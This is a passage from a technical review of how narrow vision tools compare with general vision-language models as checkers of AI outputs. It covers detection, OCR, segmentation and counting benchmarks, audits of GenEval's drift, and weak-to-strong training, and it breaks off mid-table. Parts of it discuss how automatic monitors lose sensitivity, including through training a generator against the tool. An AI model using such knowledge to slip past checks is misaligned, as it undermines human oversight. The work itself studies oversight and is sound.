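*A Comparative Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models for 2D Object Detection* (Zhou, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compares ten general models with two specialist detectors, YOLOv5 and the newer RT-DETRv4. The comparison used 1,126 difficult traffic pictures, with bad weather, glare or odd objects such as overturned trucks.

Gemini 3 had the highest mAP at loose overlap, 0.695. Its average over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 was 0.407, just behind RT-DETRv4's 0.420. So the general model was better at finding the objects and slightly worse at drawing tight boxes around them.

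For these scores, the researchers drew rulers along the top and left edges of each picture, with a numbered mark at every tenth of the width and height, so that the models could read off coordinates. Without the rulers, Gemini's score at loose overlap dropped to 0.525 and its average to 0.307, and RT-DETRv4 led on every measure. The traffic in the pictures was the same, so much of the drop presumably reflects trouble with writing down positions. A model that puts a pedestrian's box in the wrong place may still have recognized that there is a pedestrian. Box scores can therefore understate how well a general model recognizes the things it describes in a caption.

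The best model also depended on the type of difficulty. In real rain and snow, Gemini 3 did best at loose overlap. In artificially degraded images, YOLOv5 had the highest mAP at loose overlap and RT-DETRv4 the highest recall. Zhou and colleagues suggest using the general model as a slow "safety validator" behind a fast detector, so that the general model would check the tool instead of the usual reverse.

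### Drawing outlines from sight

Doctors, engineers and mapmakers often need exact outlines rather than crude boxes, and specialist tools have their largest lead in this kind of work. *MarrBench* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests ten general models on 54 classic vision tasks, such as outlining cells, finding the edges of objects, separating shadows from surfaces and estimating motion between two frames.

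MarrBench keeps the picture away from the code that the model writes. An ordinary test of this kind would let the code open the picture, so it could run an edge detector or a segmentation model, and the score would reflect that tool. In MarrBench, the model can look at the picture, zoom in, adjust the contrast and lay a grid over it. It then writes a program that draws the answer, and the testers run it on a machine that has no copy of the picture, so whatever appears in the drawing must have come through the model's own perception. A separate check rejects programs that contain an encoded image.

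Scores run from 0 to 100, with about 70% of the weight on exact pixels. Gemini 4 Argon scored 65.2, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both scored 60.2. The uncertainty ranges of these three overlap heavily. The next model, Qwen3.8-Max, scored 37.8.

Every model scored 14 to 36 points higher on coarse criteria than on exact pixels within the same tasks. In one microscope picture, the three leading models traced all 11 glands, with mask overlaps of 0.81 to 0.83, but errors in the details left their task scores between 39.7 and 65.0. Qwen3.8-Max drew 12 straight strips and scored 3.5. On a circuit board with two defects, Gemini and Qwen marked both, while Claude and GPT-6.1 Sol marked the solder bridge but missed the thin trace. Missing a defect in this way could produce a false caption as well as a bad drawing.

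Tang and colleagues also ran specialist methods, which had direct access to the pixels. A network trained to outline the blood vessels of the retina scored 97.5, and the best general model scored 18.8. A specialist led 92.8 to 84.7 at detecting which way up a picture belongs. The specialist RAFT led only 60.3 to 57.4 at optical flow, the estimation of how each pixel moves between frames.

These are the clearest wins for narrow tools on record against late-2026 models, but they are based on very little data. The comparison uses one input per task, so the retinal result comes from a single picture, and each model attempted each task once. Of the 34 specialist methods, seven matched their task exactly, 12 were stand-ins and 15 were rough adaptations. Taking the best specialist or classical method for each of the 54 tasks gives an average of 24.6, well below the leading general models, mostly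 because few of the tasks had a suitable tool.

Programs generated the scenes for 40 of the tasks, and 13 of those programs discarded scenes that a simple classical method could solve too well, which puts the tools at a disadvantage. On the other 14 tasks, which use real images, Gemini 4 Argon averaged 40.8 instead of 73.8, and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 25.4 instead of 72.4. Classical methods did better on the real images than on the generated ones. The tasks also differ, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it suggests that the headline scores overstate the general models' abilities.

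The drawing rule also handicaps the models. A model might see every branch of a vessel tree and still be unable to write a short program that reproduces it. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate losses in perception from losses in memory or programming. The 79-point gap overstates the tool's advantage in seeing for a claim such as "the vessels in the upper left are narrowed." It is much more relevant to measuring how narrow they are, because that measurement requires an outline.

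### Reading text

In their text-reading tests, Yu and colleagues count a word as correct only if its box overlaps the right place and its text matches. They compare GPT-6 Astra with PaddleOCRv5, a widely used specialist tool whose scores they take from an earlier paper.

On street photographs (ICDAR2015), Astra scored 48.9 and PaddleOCRv5 scored 25.6, averaged across overlap thresholds. Astra also led on curved text, by 53.6 to 25.7. On scanned receipts (SROIE), where the print is small and regular, PaddleOCRv5 led by 58.6 to 53.6. A dedicated page-layout detector was slightly better than Astra at finding headings, tables and other document parts, scoring 81.1 to Astra's 77.5.

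Requiring precise locations again lowers the scores. When predicted and true locations only have to overlap loosely, Astra's score on street scenes rises to 79.0 and PaddleOCRv5's to 38.2. These looser scores are the better guide for checking captions, because a checker confirming that a sign reads OPEN needs the right word but only a rough location. The general model's lead on street signs is even larger on these scores.

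Grounding PI, a newer specialist, scored 72.5 on receipts, 19 points more than Astra, and 55.7 on street scenes, seven points more. So a checker that reads text need not be worse than a frontier model, but one built around an older OCR program often will be.

### Outlines of named objects

*Promptable Concept Segmentation from Above* (2026) describes how older systems for outlining named objects often chain two tools. A detector such as Grounding DINO draws boxes, and a segmentation model turns each box into a mask, so an object the detector misses never gets an outline. SAM 3 avoids this by producing masks directly.

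The closest comparison with a recent general model uses bounding boxes, not masks. On RF20-VL, SAM 3 scored higher than Gemini 3 Pro on aerial photographs (32.3 to 27.0) but lower on most other kinds of image. Its overall score was also lower (16.3 to 21.9) when both models had only the category names.

SAM 3's accuracy varies a lot between datasets that look alike. *Taming SAM3 in the Wild* (2026) reports its scores for outlining categories in four sets of aerial images, which range from 17.7 to 54.1. On the hardest set, two methods with segmentation training scored more than 53. An overseer who tested SAM 3 on one set of aerial images could therefore be badly wrong about how it performs on another.

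The wording of a prompt can affect a narrow tool's output more than the image does. *Training-Free Generalized Few-Shot Segmentation through Open-Vocabulary Semantic Arbitration* (2026) reports that SAM 3 works with a bare name such as "aeroplane," but returned no masks on any test image when "a photo of" came before the name. The apparent cause is that SAM 3 learned from bare names. SSAV sends its detector four wordings, one of which is "a photo of." If a developer replaced that detector with SAM 3 and kept the wordings, that one would fail every time, and SSAV would score real objects as poorly supported. Benchmarks use the wording that suits the tool, so this kind of failure doesn't appear in their averages.

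### Counting

Counting error is usually measured as the average difference between the predicted and true numbers. Mao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ToolVision*, trained an 8-billion-parameter general model to call visual tools, including a specialist counter. Its average error fell from 44.7 to 11.6 on FSC-147, a set of pictures that often contain dozens or hundreds of similar objects. The training also included counting examples, apparently from the same collection, and the paper doesn't report the counter's error on its own. The result shows that an 8-billion-parameter model counts large groups badly without help, but it doesn't show how a frontier model compares with the counter.

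Yu and colleagues tested frontier models on the same pictures, but scored them on drawing boxes around every object that looks like a given example. GPT-6 Astra scored 61.0, about the same as their own specialist model at 60.3. Qwen3.7-Max scored 21.6, even though it matches Astra on everyday photographs.

Box scores don't reliably predict counting accuracy, because misses and false detections can cancel out. Recall divided by precision gives the number of boxes drawn for each real object. By this measure, Astra draws about 98 boxes for every 100 objects in the drone pictures, so its total would be nearly right even though a third of the boxes match nothing. Grounding DINO draws about 37, nearly all of them correct, so its total would be far too low. A checker that compares totals would reject an accurate caption if it used Grounding DINO, and with Astra it might accept a count that is right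 only by luck. A poor counter can still help a model that treats its counts as evidence, as GroundCount showed with a detector slightly less accurate than the model it helped.

### Who leads on each task

The table lists the main results. Each margin is in points on that test's own scale, so margins can't be compared across rows.

| Task | Kind of image | Narrow tool | General model | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
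| Finding common objects, loose boxes | Everyday photographs | Grounding DINO, 81.4 | GPT-6 Astra, 79.8 | Tool, by 1.6 |
| Finding rare objects, points | Everyday photographs | Grounding DINO, 55.1 | GPT-6 Astra, 77.1 | General model, by 22 |
| Finding objects in crowds, averaged overlaps | Crowded scenes | Grounding PI, 74.5 | GPT-6 Astra, 65.0 | Tool, by 9.5 |
| Finding unfamiliar objects, names only | 20 specialized datasets | LLMDet, 17.2 | Gemini 3 Pro, 21.9 | General model, by 4.7 |
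| The same, with ten examples per category | 20 specialized datasets | Fine-tuned Grounding DINO, 33.4 | Gemini 3 Pro, 26.4 | Tool, by 7.0 |
| Finding road users, averaged overlaps | Difficult traffic scenes | RT-DETRv4, 42.0 | Gemini 3 with rulers, 40.7 | Tool, by 1.3 |
| Outlining blood vessels | One retinal image | Retinal network, 97.5 | Best of ten models, 18.8 | Tool, by 78.7 |
| Estimating motion | One set of frames | RAFT, 60.3 | Best of ten models, 57.4 | Tool, by 2.9 |
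| Reading and locating text | Street scenes | PaddleOCRv5, 25.6 | GPT-6 Astra, 48.9 | General model, by 23.3 |
| Reading and locating text | Scanned receipts | PaddleOCRv5, 58.6 | GPT-6 Astra, 53.6 | Tool, by 5.0 |
| Locating many similar objects | Pictures used for counting | GroundAnything-VLM, 60.3 | GPT-6 Astra, 61.0 | General model, by 0.7 |

The narrow tools do better when they were trained on similar pictures or when the test rewards exact positions, while the general models do better on rare things, text in everyday scenes, and phrases that need context. None of the rows covers pictures from AI image generators, on which an older detector can do much worse.

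### Why average accuracy doesn't show which errors a tool catches

Each row in the table compares two averages over the same pictures, so it doesn't show whether the tool succeeds on the pictures where the model fails. On LVIS at loose overlap, Astra misses about 29% of the labeled objects and Grounding DINO finds about 53% of them. Given those figures, Grounding DINO could be finding all of the objects that Astra misses, or none of them. The testers would have to publish results for each object to show how many it finds.

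The benchmarks also test the tools differently from how a caption checker uses them. Detection tests score a tool largely on objects that are in the picture, but caption checking depends on how the tool responds when asked to find an object that isn't there, often one that would fit the scene well. High precision on a test is useful here only if the test included many such requests. The adversarial questions in POPE are closer to this use than any of the detection benchmarks are.

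ToolVision tests whether individual questions need a tool. Mao and colleagues had their model answer each question 16 times without tools and kept the questions it got right at most half the time. The model then tried each remaining question eight more times with tools available. They counted a question as clearly needing a tool if the model was right at least twice after using a tool and at most once without using one. Of the 24,921 questions in their final training set, 8,460 met this standard. They stress that a question may need a tool for one model but not for a stronger one, so the results don't carry over when the model changes.

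That procedure measures whether a tool helps the model answer, but an overseer needs to know the tool's sensitivity (the share of false claims it catches) and its false-alarm rate (the share of true claims it flags). Measuring these requires collecting false claims that the current model actually made, mixing them with true ones, and running the tool on both without showing the model the results. This works whether the tool or the model has the higher average score, but it takes more labeling as models improve. If 5% of a model's claims are false, people have to label about 2,000 claims to find 100 false ones, and at 1% they have to label about 10,000.

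## Human audits: a fixed detector judging ever better image generators

People have already done this kind of labeling for GenEval, which has used the same detector to grade image generators since 2023. The generators have improved enormously in those roughly three years, so this is the closest evidence to a direct test of whether a narrow tool can keep judging models as they get better. The critical point comes when a generator errs less often than the detector that grades it.

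### How GenEval grades a picture

*GENEVAL* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) uses 553 short prompts written from templates. 80 ask for a single object, 99 for two different objects, 80 for two to four of the same object, 94 for an object of a given color, 100 for two objects in a given relative position, and 100 for two objects that each have a given color. All the objects come from the 80 categories in COCO, a collection of labeled everyday photographs, because the detector was trained on those categories.

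Suppose the prompt is "a photo of a white toilet and a red apple." Mask2Former, a detector trained on COCO, finds and outlines the objects in the picture. GenEval keeps those with a confidence above 0.3 and rejects the picture if the toilet or the apple is missing. It then crops the picture to each object and paints the background gray. CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches text, compares each crop with ten color names, and the best match must be the color the prompt gives for that object.

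Counting needs a stricter confidence cut-off because the detector draws many extra low-confidence boxes when a picture contains several objects of one kind. Raising the cut-off to 0.9 improved agreement with people from 0.37 to 0.65 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

For position, the program does arithmetic on the boxes. If $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the horizontal centers of two boxes and $w_A$ and $w_B$ are their widths, then B is to the right of A when

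$$x_B > x_A + 0.1\,(w_A + w_B)$$

The last term is a margin, so two objects that nearly coincide don't count as left or right of each other. A picture passes only if it meets every requirement, and each rejection comes with a reason, such as a missing object or a wrong count.

### Agreement with people in 2023

Ghosh and colleagues had five annotators judge each of 1,200 pictures. Stable Diffusion 2.1 and a stronger generator called IF-XL generated 400 each, and the other 400 were web images that a search program had matched to the prompts. GenEval agreed with the annotators on 83% of the pictures, while pairs of annotators agreed on 88%. On the 860 pictures where all five annotators agreed, GenEval matched them 91% of the time.

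Some of the results already suggested that GenEval might be less reliable on better generators. On single-object prompts, GenEval agreed with people on 95% of the pictures, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was about zero. Nearly all those pictures were correct, so a judge that accepted everything would have agreed with people about as often. People also scored the generators higher than GenEval did. The gap was 7 points for Stable Diffusion 2.1 (57% to 50%) and 11 points for IF-XL, the better generator (72% to 61%).

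### The audit of December 2025

Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, repeated the comparison with eight generators. Each generator made one picture for each of the 553 prompts, and six made a second set from longer, rewritten versions of the prompts. Three people judged every picture, giving 23,226 judgments, and the majority answer counted. Annotators were asked separately whether the picture matched the prompt and whether the objects were well formed, to help them avoid confusing the two. They were unanimous on 85.1% of the pictures.

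The table gives the results without rewriting. The last column follows from the other two.

| Generator | GenEval's score | People's score | Lowest possible share of rejections that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5% | 56.6% | 7% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 69.8% | 75.2% | 18% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6% | 77.0% | 24% |
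| Flux.1-dev | 62.9% | 73.1% | 27% |
| Bagel | 78.8% | 87.7% | 42% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% | 72% |

Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift, meaning that a fixed automatic judge agrees less with human judgment as the models it judges change. Papers on new generators often report gains of two or three points on GenEval, which are much smaller than GenEval's error on the newest generators. With rewritten prompts, people accepted at least 94.8% of the pictures from each of the last four generators in the table, but GenEval scored those generators between 79.6% and 87.2%, making them seem to have much more room to improve than they did.

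GenEval also misranks generators, placing Gemini below Bagel even though people's acceptance rate was about five percentage points higher for Gemini's pictures. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), a report on a newer generator, describes similar reversals. GPT-Image-2 ranked first in human preference among six recent generators but in the middle on GenEval, and a weaker version of the Boogu team's own model scored 0.92 while the stronger one scored 0.85. Human preference depends on beauty and style as well as accuracy, so the report's evidence is weaker than the audit's.

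### What a rejection is worth

GenEval rejects 24.6% of Gemini's pictures, and people reject 6.9%. That is about 136 pictures and 38 pictures out of 553. Even if GenEval caught all 38 real failures, the other 98 rejections would be false alarms:

$$\frac{24.6 - 6.9}{24.6} \approx 72\%$$

This is a minimum. If GenEval caught only 80% of the real failures, 78% of its rejections would be false alarms. With rewritten prompts, the minimum rises to 82%.

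For Stable Diffusion 2.1, GenEval rejected 55.2% of the pictures and people rejected 57.5%. These similar totals don't prove that GenEval and people rejected the same pictures, but if the 83% agreement from 2023 also held here, only about 13% of GenEval's rejections would be false alarms. A GenEval rejection was therefore probably right for this generator, the oldest, but is probably wrong for the newest, although the tool hasn't changed.

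GenEval could still help people find Gemini's failures. If its sensitivity were 80%, a reviewer would look at about 4.5 rejected pictures to find each real failure, compared with 14.5 pictures chosen at random. The audit doesn't report the sensitivity, so the actual reduction is unknown.

### Rarer failures and stranger pictures

Part of the drift follows from Bayes' rule, since real failures became rarer. Suppose GenEval had the same sensitivity, 81%, and the same false-alarm rate, 20%, for every generator. These rates, chosen to fit the top and bottom rows of the table, would give Stable Diffusion 2.1 a score of 44.9% and Gemini 75.8%. They also come within a point of the actual scores for Stable Diffusion XL and Flux.1-dev. The other four generators scored about four to six points higher than these rates predict. GenEval could therefore have produced nearly all of the growth in the gap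 between the first and last rows with fixed error rates.

Kamath and colleagues emphasize a different cause: the pictures have become less like the detector's training data. In one of their examples, Bagel put a toothbrush where the prompt asked, but the detector labeled it a bird. In COCO, toothbrushes tend to appear in bathrooms and in people's hands, and birds in the sky. *Echo-4o* (2025) notes that GenEval often rejects correct pictures of a green hotdog. Older generators presumably failed at such prompts more often, so the detector seldom had to recognize a correct version.

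The audit gives some evidence for this second explanation. With rewritten prompts, people accepted 96.7% of Gemini's pictures and 94.8% of Qwen-Image's, so real failures were rare for both. But GenEval rejected 17.9% of Gemini's pictures and only 12.8% of Qwen-Image's. However many of the real failures it caught, it must have wrongly rejected between 15% and 19% of Gemini's correct pictures and between 8% and 14% of Qwen-Image's. Chance may explain some of the difference, since each set has only 553 pictures, but Gemini's pictures were probably harder for the tools to judge.

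Readers can't tell from the scores which part of GenEval failed. If the prompt asks for a suitcase under a table, the objects' bounding boxes overlap heavily in a correct picture, and the position rule may reject the picture even though the detector found both objects. Graying out the background also works badly for objects with holes, because the program may treat what shows through a hole as part of the object. Developers sometimes train generators with GenEval as the reward, which could teach a generator to draw things the way this detector recognizes them.

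The standard people applied may also have changed. They accepted 57% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1 in 2023 and 42.5% in 2025. The earlier study covered 100 prompts and asked different questions, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, IF-XL's gap in 2023 was 11 points, the same as Qwen-Image's in 2025, which makes the steady widening in the table look less certain. This doesn't affect the 72% figure, which depends only on the Gemini results.

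### When a general model settles the dispute

In *EPIC*, Mun, Cho and Ok (2026) reached a similar result without human annotators. They built a system that draws a picture, tests it with perception tools, and edits or redraws it until the tools accept every requirement. When they ran it on GenEval with four pictures per prompt, GenEval rejected 227 of the 2,212 pictures. GPT-5.5, a general model from OpenAI, judged that 190 of the rejected pictures (84%) met the requirements.

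GPT-5.5 accepted all 19 pictures that GenEval had rejected for prompts naming only one or two objects. It also accepted 32 of the 36 rejected for prompts about position, 35 of 41 for counting, 75 of 90 for a pair of colors, and 29 of 41 for a single color. In several of these cases, GenEval had reported a missing object, such as a baseball bat or a black teddy bear. If GPT-5.5 was right each time, GenEval correctly rejected fewer than 2% of the system's pictures.

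The result fits the 2025 human audit, but this time a general vision model, GPT-5.5, judged which pictures were correct instead of people. Narrow tools are supposed to help oversee models of this kind, so anyone who accepts GPT-5.5's judgments against the detector is already trusting a general model over the tool. That may be reasonable, but it needs evidence from a source other than GPT-5.5.

A judge biased toward answering "yes" would also inflate the figure of 190. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) found this bias among weaker question-answering judges, using 1,810 hand-labeled questions about 100 pictures. Mun and colleagues don't measure whether GPT-5.5 has the same bias on GenEval pictures. The check also covered only pictures that GenEval rejected, so it can't show how many bad pictures GenEval accepted. At ten seconds each, one person could review all 227 pictures in under 40 minutes.

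### Asking one question per element

Kamath and colleagues' replacement, GenEval 2, changes both the prompts and the judge. Its 800 prompts each contain three to ten elements, called atoms. "Three pink pigs" has three atoms (the number, the color and the animal), and "three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has five. Half of the 40 objects in the prompts come from outside COCO.

The harder prompts make failures common again. People found that Gemini 2.5 Flash Image satisfied every atom in 31.0% of the prompts they checked. With 69% of pictures failing, even a judge with the fixed rates used above would be right in about 90% of its rejections. This helps any judge, but only until generators improve. Mun and colleagues' system raised one generator's automatic prompt-level score on GenEval 2 from 34.2% to 71.5%, although nobody has reported a human count for those pictures.

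The new judge, Soft-TIFA, uses a VQA model instead of a detector. A template turns each atom into a question, so no part of the prompt goes unchecked. The VQA model, Qwen3-VL-8B, then gives a probability $p_i$ to the correct answer for each of the $N$ atoms. These probabilities are the "soft" scores, which preserve the model's uncertainty where a plain yes or no would lose it. Soft-TIFA combines them with two kinds of mean:

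$$\text{arithmetic mean} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \qquad \text{geometric mean} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} p_i\right)^{1/N}$$

Suppose a picture shows four pink pigs, and the model assigns the correct answers probabilities of 0.98 for the pigs, 0.95 for the color and 0.20 for the number. The arithmetic mean is 0.71, which reflects that most atoms are right. The geometric mean is 0.57, because the one low value pulls it down further. Kamath and colleagues use the arithmetic mean to estimate how many atoms a generator gets right and the geometric mean to estimate how many whole prompts it gets right.

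In a comparison of judges on random pairs of one correct and one incorrect picture, Soft-TIFA with the geometric mean scored the correct picture higher 94.5% of the time. VQAScore, which uses one question about the whole prompt, did so 92.4% of the time, and the original TIFA, which counts right answers to questions from a language model, did so 91.6% of the time.

Good sorting doesn't guarantee accurate totals. By the geometric mean, all eight generators score too high, with Gemini at 44.6% compared with 31.0% from people. The geometric mean isn't the probability that every atom is right, which would be 0.19 in the pigs example if the answers were independent. The arithmetic means are closer to the human figures. Gemini's is 82.8%, compared with 84.4% from people. The VQA model also scores actions such as chasing far too low, giving four leading generators an average of 31.4%, while people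 gave them 65.0%.

### Question-answering judges drift too

Many benchmarks had already replaced detectors with general vision-language models as judges. *Echo-4o* introduces a version of GenEval graded by GPT-4.1, and *UniGenBench++* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge each requirement. Kamath and colleagues used three VQA models, released in August 2024, January 2025 and September 2025, to test whether this change solves the problem.

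With VQAScore, each of the three sorted pictures well when the generator was older than the judge, and less well as the generators became newer. A general judge that nobody updates can therefore fall behind just as a detector can. Splitting the prompt into atoms reduced the decline. It also made the age of the judge matter less overall:

| VQA model | Whole prompt (VQAScore) | One question per atom (Soft-TIFA, geometric mean) |
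|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL, August 2024 | 87.0% | 93.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, January 2025 | 88.1% | 93.0% |
| Qwen3-VL, September 2025 | 92.4% | 94.5% |
| GPT-4o | 91.2% | 90.6% |

GPT-4o is an exception, since splitting the prompt slightly lowered its result. Kamath and colleagues suggest that small questions may make the judge less sensitive to changes in the pictures, but they don't test this explanation. They also warn that Soft-TIFA could show the same drift over a longer period, and recommend continual audits.

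A second judge is a partial safeguard. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) reports GenEval 2 results from both the official judge and a larger model, InternVL3.5-38B, which answers the same questions. This can reveal a gain that appears with only one judge, but not an error that both make. *GenOlympiad* (2026) found more than 96% agreement between each pair of three general judges. But on 117 questions that required closer evidence, the general judge agreed with people only 68.4% of the time when asked directly, and 91.5% after an added step that grounded its answer in evidence.

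### Updating the narrow tools instead

GenEval's tools are old, so its decline doesn't show that narrow tools in general have become poor judges. The choice of detector can matter a lot. When *EdiVal-Agent* (2025), a test of image editing, replaced Grounding DINO with the weaker detector OWL-ViT, its agreement with people fell from 81.3% to 53.7%.

*NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) combines four recent tools to grade images against prompts that forbid something, such as "a non-red cup." The tools detect objects, refine their outlines, identify colors and materials, and estimate depth. On 600 pictures, each labeled by three people, the combination agreed with the human labels at a kappa of 0.72. Of eight question-answering judges, only Qwen3-VL-32B did better, at 0.74, and it is about 26 times as large. All eight judges were less accurate when a question contained the negation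 ("is the bench non-wooden?"), whereas the tools receive no questions. The researchers chose some of the tools' cut-offs using 140 of the same pictures, so the comparison somewhat favors the tools.

People accepted only 34.3% of these pictures. The tools rejected about 379, and 31 of those rejections (8%) were false alarms. They caught about 88% of the pictures that people rejected and wrongly rejected about 15% of the ones that people accepted. If they kept these rates on a generator that fails as rarely as Gemini did on GenEval, about 70% of their rejections would be false alarms. The figure for Qwen3-VL-32B, a much larger general judge, would be about 73%. Both the modern tools and the larger judge would then be close to GenEval's current share of false alarms, because failures had become rare. This assumes that the rates would carry over to different prompts, which they may not.

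Mun and colleagues' own checker also uses newer tools, including SAM 3. They had GPT-5.6 Sol judge 1,000 of its decisions on single requirements. When the checker confirmed a requirement, it was right 91.7% of the time, but it confirmed only 61.8% of the requirements that were met. The low confirmation rate is partly deliberate, because the checker can answer "uncertain" and the system treats that as unconfirmed. As with Grounding DINO on rare objects, a confirmation is good evidence that a requirement was met, while a failure to confirm is much weaker evidence that it wasn't.

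### From generated pictures to descriptions of photographs

The effect of rare errors is the same for captions as for generated images. The detector also makes the same kind of mistake in both. For example, it misses a toothbrush that is in the picture and mentioned in the prompt or caption.

The change in the pictures mostly doesn't carry over to captions of photographs. A photograph stays the same however good the model describing it becomes, and a detector trained on photographs is well suited to it. The text does change, because better models may name rarer objects or describe them in finer detail. VBackChecker, for instance, wrongly flagged true descriptions by GPT-4o far more often than those by the much weaker Fuyu-8B. A detector could therefore come to agree less with human judgment of captions too. Unusual photographs would also cause some of the same errors as generated pictures,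 since a toothbrush against the sky is just as unfamiliar to the detector in a real photograph.

GenEval is easy to audit in one respect, because its tools can check nearly everything in its prompts. An audit of a caption checker would also have to count the claims its tools never checked.

The audits also depended on people being able to tell whether the detector was right. Anyone can see whether a picture contains a toothbrush, so a majority of three annotators was a good standard even after the detector had fallen behind the generators. But if a general model can read license plates that are too blurred for people, a vote among annotators can't establish whether a detector that disagrees with the model has found a real error. The auditors would need another source for the answer, such as a sharper photograph of the same car.

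## Training experiments: narrow tools as teachers and as reward

So far, the tools have checked finished outputs. A developer can also use a tool to train a model, either by having the model imitate the tool's labels or by rewarding outputs that the tool scores highly. A mistake in checking affects only the output being checked, but a model trained this way can learn any mistake that the tool makes consistently.

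Training a generator against a tool can also stop the tool from catching that generator's errors. Suppose 300 of a generator's 1,000 pictures are wrong and the tool rejects 80% of those, so 60 wrong pictures pass. If training then eliminates everything the tool would reject, the only wrong pictures left are ones it accepts. Its sensitivity on this generator has fallen from 80% to zero, although the tool hasn't changed. A fixed judge can drift from human judgment without any training against it, as GenEval did, but here the training causes the loss.

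### Learning from a weaker teacher

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, fine-tuned a small language model on correct labels for half of a dataset. That model labeled the other half, and the researchers fine-tuned a larger model on those labels, mistakes included. The larger model, called the student, consistently became more accurate than its teacher. They measured the improvement as the performance gap recovered (PGR):

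$$\text{PGR} = \frac{s - s_{\text{weak}}}{s_{\text{ceiling}} - s_{\text{weak}}}$$

Here $s_{\text{weak}}$ is the teacher's accuracy, $s$ is the student's accuracy after training on the teacher's labels, and $s_{\text{ceiling}}$ is the student's accuracy after training on correct labels. A PGR of 0 means the student only matches its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means the teacher's labels worked as well as correct ones.

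An experiment in *Vision Superalignment* by Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024) gives a worked example. The teacher, a ResNet50 network, was right on 80.36% of test pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. The student, a ViT-B network, reached 82.51% with the teacher's labels and 83.53% with correct ones:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{82.51 - 80.36}{83.53 - 80.36} = \frac{2.15}{3.17} \approx 0.68$$

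The student recovered 68% of the gap, but the gap was small, so its error rate fell only from 19.6% to 17.5%. Measuring PGR also requires correct labels, so nobody can calculate it for a task that only the student can do well.

A student can surpass its teacher when the teacher's mistakes are random. If the teacher mislabels one kettle in ten at random, a student that already groups kettles together will learn the correct label from the other nine. But if the teacher calls every steel kettle a saucepan, the student best matches the teacher's labels by repeating the mistake. Burns and colleagues cite such systematic errors as one reason learning from an imperfect teacher may be difficult.

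In their own experiments, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks when its teacher was as weak as GPT-2. Students recovered much less when the task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. On chess puzzles, some students with very weak teachers did worse than the same model with no fine-tuning.

### Image classifiers as teachers

Guo and colleagues ran many such experiments with image classifiers. On CIFAR-100, a set of tiny pictures in 100 classes, a ResNet50 student reached 74.67% accuracy after learning from a MobileNet-V2 teacher with 66.85%. The student's ceiling was 80.43%, so it recovered 58% of the gap between the teacher and that ceiling (the PGR). PGR reached 81% with a better teacher and a different student.

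A weak teacher can also make a model less accurate when better information is available. When the researchers gave ResNet50 the correct labels along with MobileNet-V2's predictions, ordinary imitation lowered its accuracy from 80.43% to 78.64%. A developer who adds a detector's labels to careful human labels could have the same problem.

One remedy is to let the student hold on to some of its own answers. Burns and colleagues did this by minimizing

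$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(f, f_w) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(f, \hat{f})$$

where $f$ is the student's set of probabilities, $f_w$ is the teacher's, and $\hat{f}$ is the student's own top answer treated as certain. CE, or cross-entropy, is a penalty for mismatch, and $\alpha$ sets how much the student's own answer counts. With this loss, GPT-4 recovered nearly 80% of the gap on language tasks.

Guo and colleagues choose a separate $\alpha$ for each picture, so that a confident student can rely more on itself. Their printed formula doesn't do this, however. At its basic setting it simplifies to

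$$\alpha = \frac{p_{\text{teacher's answer}}}{p_{\text{teacher's answer}} + p_{\text{own answer}}}$$

where both probabilities are the student's. This is never more than one half, and it is smallest when the student confidently disagrees with the teacher. The method still raised ResNet50 to 80.98% in the experiment with correct labels. On ImageNet with the teacher's labels alone, it was only 0.19 points better than ordinary imitation, so most of the student's lead over its teacher there must have another cause, probably its earlier training on unlabeled pictures.

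Liu and Alahi (2024), in *Co-Supervised Learning*, studied a wider gap between teacher and student. Their teacher was built on AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, and their student on a much stronger image encoder from the DINO family. They trained several versions of the teacher for different lengths of time, and PGR fell steadily as the teacher got worse.

They then replaced the single teacher with up to eight specialists, each covering 125 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The student first learns from a generalist. For each picture, the system then finds the specialist whose answer best matches the student's current guess and trains the student on that specialist's label. It repeats this with narrower specialists and discards labels that are too far from the student's predictions. With eight specialists, PGR was more than 15% higher than with one generalist. In a second experiment, with six specialists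 for six styles of picture, the gain was 14% to 17%.

Choosing the right specialist is a large part of the task. When the researchers always picked the right one, each doubling of the number of specialists raised the teachers' accuracy by more than five points. But with eight specialists, knowing which one to ask already rules out 875 of the 1,000 classes. When the system made the choice, accuracy rose by about two thirds as much.

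Caption checking mostly avoids this difficulty because the claim being checked determines which tool to use. It should also not let the student help pick its teacher or discard the teacher's labels, because the student can then keep its own confident mistakes. That is acceptable when the goal is to raise accuracy, but bad for oversight.

### CLIP and its weaker teachers

In *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification*, Li, Erfani and colleagues (2025) used CLIP as the student. CLIP can already compare a picture with a class name, as it does with color names in GenEval. The teachers were ordinary image classifiers they had fine-tuned on correct labels for 345 classes. Each teacher then labeled new pictures to train CLIP.

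The simplest method trains a classifier on top of CLIP to reproduce the teacher's answers. The researchers' own method represents each class by a list of numbers, called a prototype, and assigns a picture to the class with the most similar prototype. Each prototype starts as CLIP's encoding of "a photo of a" followed by the class name. Training adjusts only the prototypes so that CLIP's probabilities move closer to the teacher's.

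| Kind of picture | Teacher | CLIP, simplest method | CLIP, prototypes | CLIP, correct labels | PGR with prototypes |
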